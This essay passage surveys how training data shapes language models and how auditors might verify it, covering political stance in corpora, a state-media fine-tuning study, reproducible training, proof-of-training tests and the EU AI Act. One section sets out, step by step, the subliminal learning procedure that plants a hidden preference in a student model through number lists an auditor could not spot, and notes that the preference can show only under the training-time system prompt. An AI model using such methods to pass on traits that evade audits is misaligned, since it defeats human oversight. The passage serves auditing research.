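Political opinions seem to match the data better. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3 and two other models with public training data, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used language models to label samples of the documents on eight issues, such as migration and welfare, and calculated

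stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

They also asked each model whether it agreed with 239 policy statements, varying the wording to collect 2,160 answers per statement. The correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88.

The corpora used for base models had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's opinions would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link between corpus and opinions as an association and don't claim that changing the data would change the opinions. The similarity between the corpora also suggests that different ways of filtering web text have little effect on its political direction, although the strength of the stances on foreign and economic policy did differ.

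An experiment can provide better evidence of cause. Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or random web pages. All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers were more favourable than the original's almost 80% of the time. For example, the original model generated an answer that China is an autocracy, while the retrained model generated an answer that it is not.

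The comparison with other news shows that the effect didn't come merely from training on Chinese text about China. The experiment shows what such articles can do to a model trained on little Chinese text, but it doesn't show how much of any commercial model's slant they caused. Measuring that would require retraining the commercial model without the articles, as Marcus imagines a developer doing with Reddit posts. Only someone with the corpus and a great deal of computing power could attempt this.

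### Data that looks harmless

An engineer with the source code of Volkswagen's firmware could have read the rule that switched between the two sets of values. An auditor would find no such rule in a training corpus, and the text that causes a behaviour may contain no reference to it.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

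1. Tell one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Delete every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and the marks between them.
3. Fine-tune another model, the student, on what is left, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's animal. An auditor could read every line of the fine-tuning data and see only numbers.

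Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained their student models with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. A setting called the rank determines how many. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% at rank 32 but only 22.0% at rank 256. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

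It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of every conversation. At rank 32, removing the prompt the student was trained with lowered the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. An auditor who tested the student without that prompt could easily have missed the preference.

This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait. It is also a good argument against the claim that data is source code, because the same file of numbers can have a large effect or none, depending on settings that aren't in the file. Despite this fragility, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through a service whose methods OpenAI doesn't publish. Other research in late 2026 found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model behave harmfully.

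Reading the training data may still give an auditor good leads. All three teams that succeeded in the 2025 hidden-objective audit had both the data and the weights.

### Recompiling a program and retraining a model

Publishing a corpus doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on it. With ordinary software, outsiders can use a reproducible build to check that a binary came from the published source code. The developers specify the exact compiler and remove anything that would make two compilations differ, such as the current time. Anyone can then compile the source code and compare the result with the vendor's binary, bit for bit.

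Checking by retraining the model takes much more computing power. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Even then, the retrained weights wouldn't exactly match the originals.

Some of the differences are easy to prevent. A developer can record the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and an auditor can reuse them. Differences caused by hardware are harder to prevent. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8,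 which rounds to 101. Different processors divide up the work differently, so they add numbers in different orders. Every training step builds on the previous one, so tiny differences can grow.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that three types of Nvidia processor produced different weights even with the same software, data order and random numbers. Models that differ in this way can have similar overall accuracy but make quite different predictions. An auditor who retrained a hiring model could therefore get a model that performs equally well on average but rejects different applicants.

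Srivastava and colleagues also found a way to make the weights match. The developer and the auditor both calculate with extra digits and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences. Their results can still differ when a number falls close to a rounding boundary. If one processor gets 2.4999 and the other gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded such numbers, and the auditor copies those choices where necessary. With this method, the researchers trained an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuned a language model with 117 million, and got identical results on all three processors. Today's largest language models have more than a thousand times as many weights.

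Exact matches make disputes easy to settle. Both sides store a fingerprint of the weights at regular intervals. If their final fingerprints differ, they compare the fingerprints from halfway through training to see which half contains the first disagreement, then repeat the process on that half. With 1,000 saved points, about ten comparisons identify the interval in which they first disagree, and a judge has to rerun only that part of the training.

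### Proving which data produced the weights

Choi and colleagues wanted a check that takes much less computation than retraining. In their scheme, the developer gives a trusted auditor a transcript containing the training data in the order it was used, the code, the settings, and copies of the weights saved during training. A dishonest developer might leave data out of the transcript or fake the saved weights. The auditor can repeat a few stretches of training and see whether the results come close to the saved weights, but repeating every stretch would take too much computation.

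A cheaper test relies on the fact that models remember best what they have just seen. For a document d and saved weights W, let

M(d, W) = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on d

If the developer used d between the fourth and fifth saved copies, M should jump between those two copies. Choi and colleagues confirmed this pattern in GPT-2 and in the Pythia models, where M then faded gradually.

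The auditor can also estimate the largest share of the listed documents that the developer could have skipped. Suppose the auditor measures the jump for texts kept out of training and finds the level that 10% of them fall below. If the developer had used none of the listed documents, about 10% of those documents should fall below that level too. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of them.

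A dishonest developer could still invent a training history that leads to the real weights, for example by claiming that training started from weights very close to the final ones. To prevent this, the developer has to commit in advance to a random number that fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data.

The tests can add as little as 1.3% to the cost of training, but they offer no mathematical guarantee. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests almost certainly won't detect a transcript that is wrong about only a few documents, so the tests couldn't establish whether a developer had secretly used one author's novel. Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always memorise recent data in the way the test assumes.

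Cryptographic proofs would give a guarantee but are far too slow. One recent system that Srivastava and colleagues cite took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 inputs for a fairly small image network. Special processors that certify what they have run are faster, but an attacker who extracts the secret key from one can defeat the whole scheme.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but not the corpus itself. The requirement began in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources in general terms. For text they collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content,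 though small companies list fewer. They don't have to list individual works.

Such a summary gives an auditor a rough idea of the mix and the sources but can't show whether the developer used a particular document. A list of domains also wouldn't reveal most of the copied state media that Waight and colleagues found, because it was on sites that didn't belong to the government or the press. Cen and Alur expect disclosure to encourage better habits among developers, but doubt that strict rules about the contents of training data would work. Developers can easily get round such rules, because a model's behaviour depends on so much else.

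The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can find out more than the public. It can demand technical documentation, which must explain how the developer obtained and filtered the data and how it looked for bias. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. If the documents aren't enough, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. For an evaluation, the Act allows the Commission to request access to the model through "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but doesn't say whether that covers the training corpus. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026.
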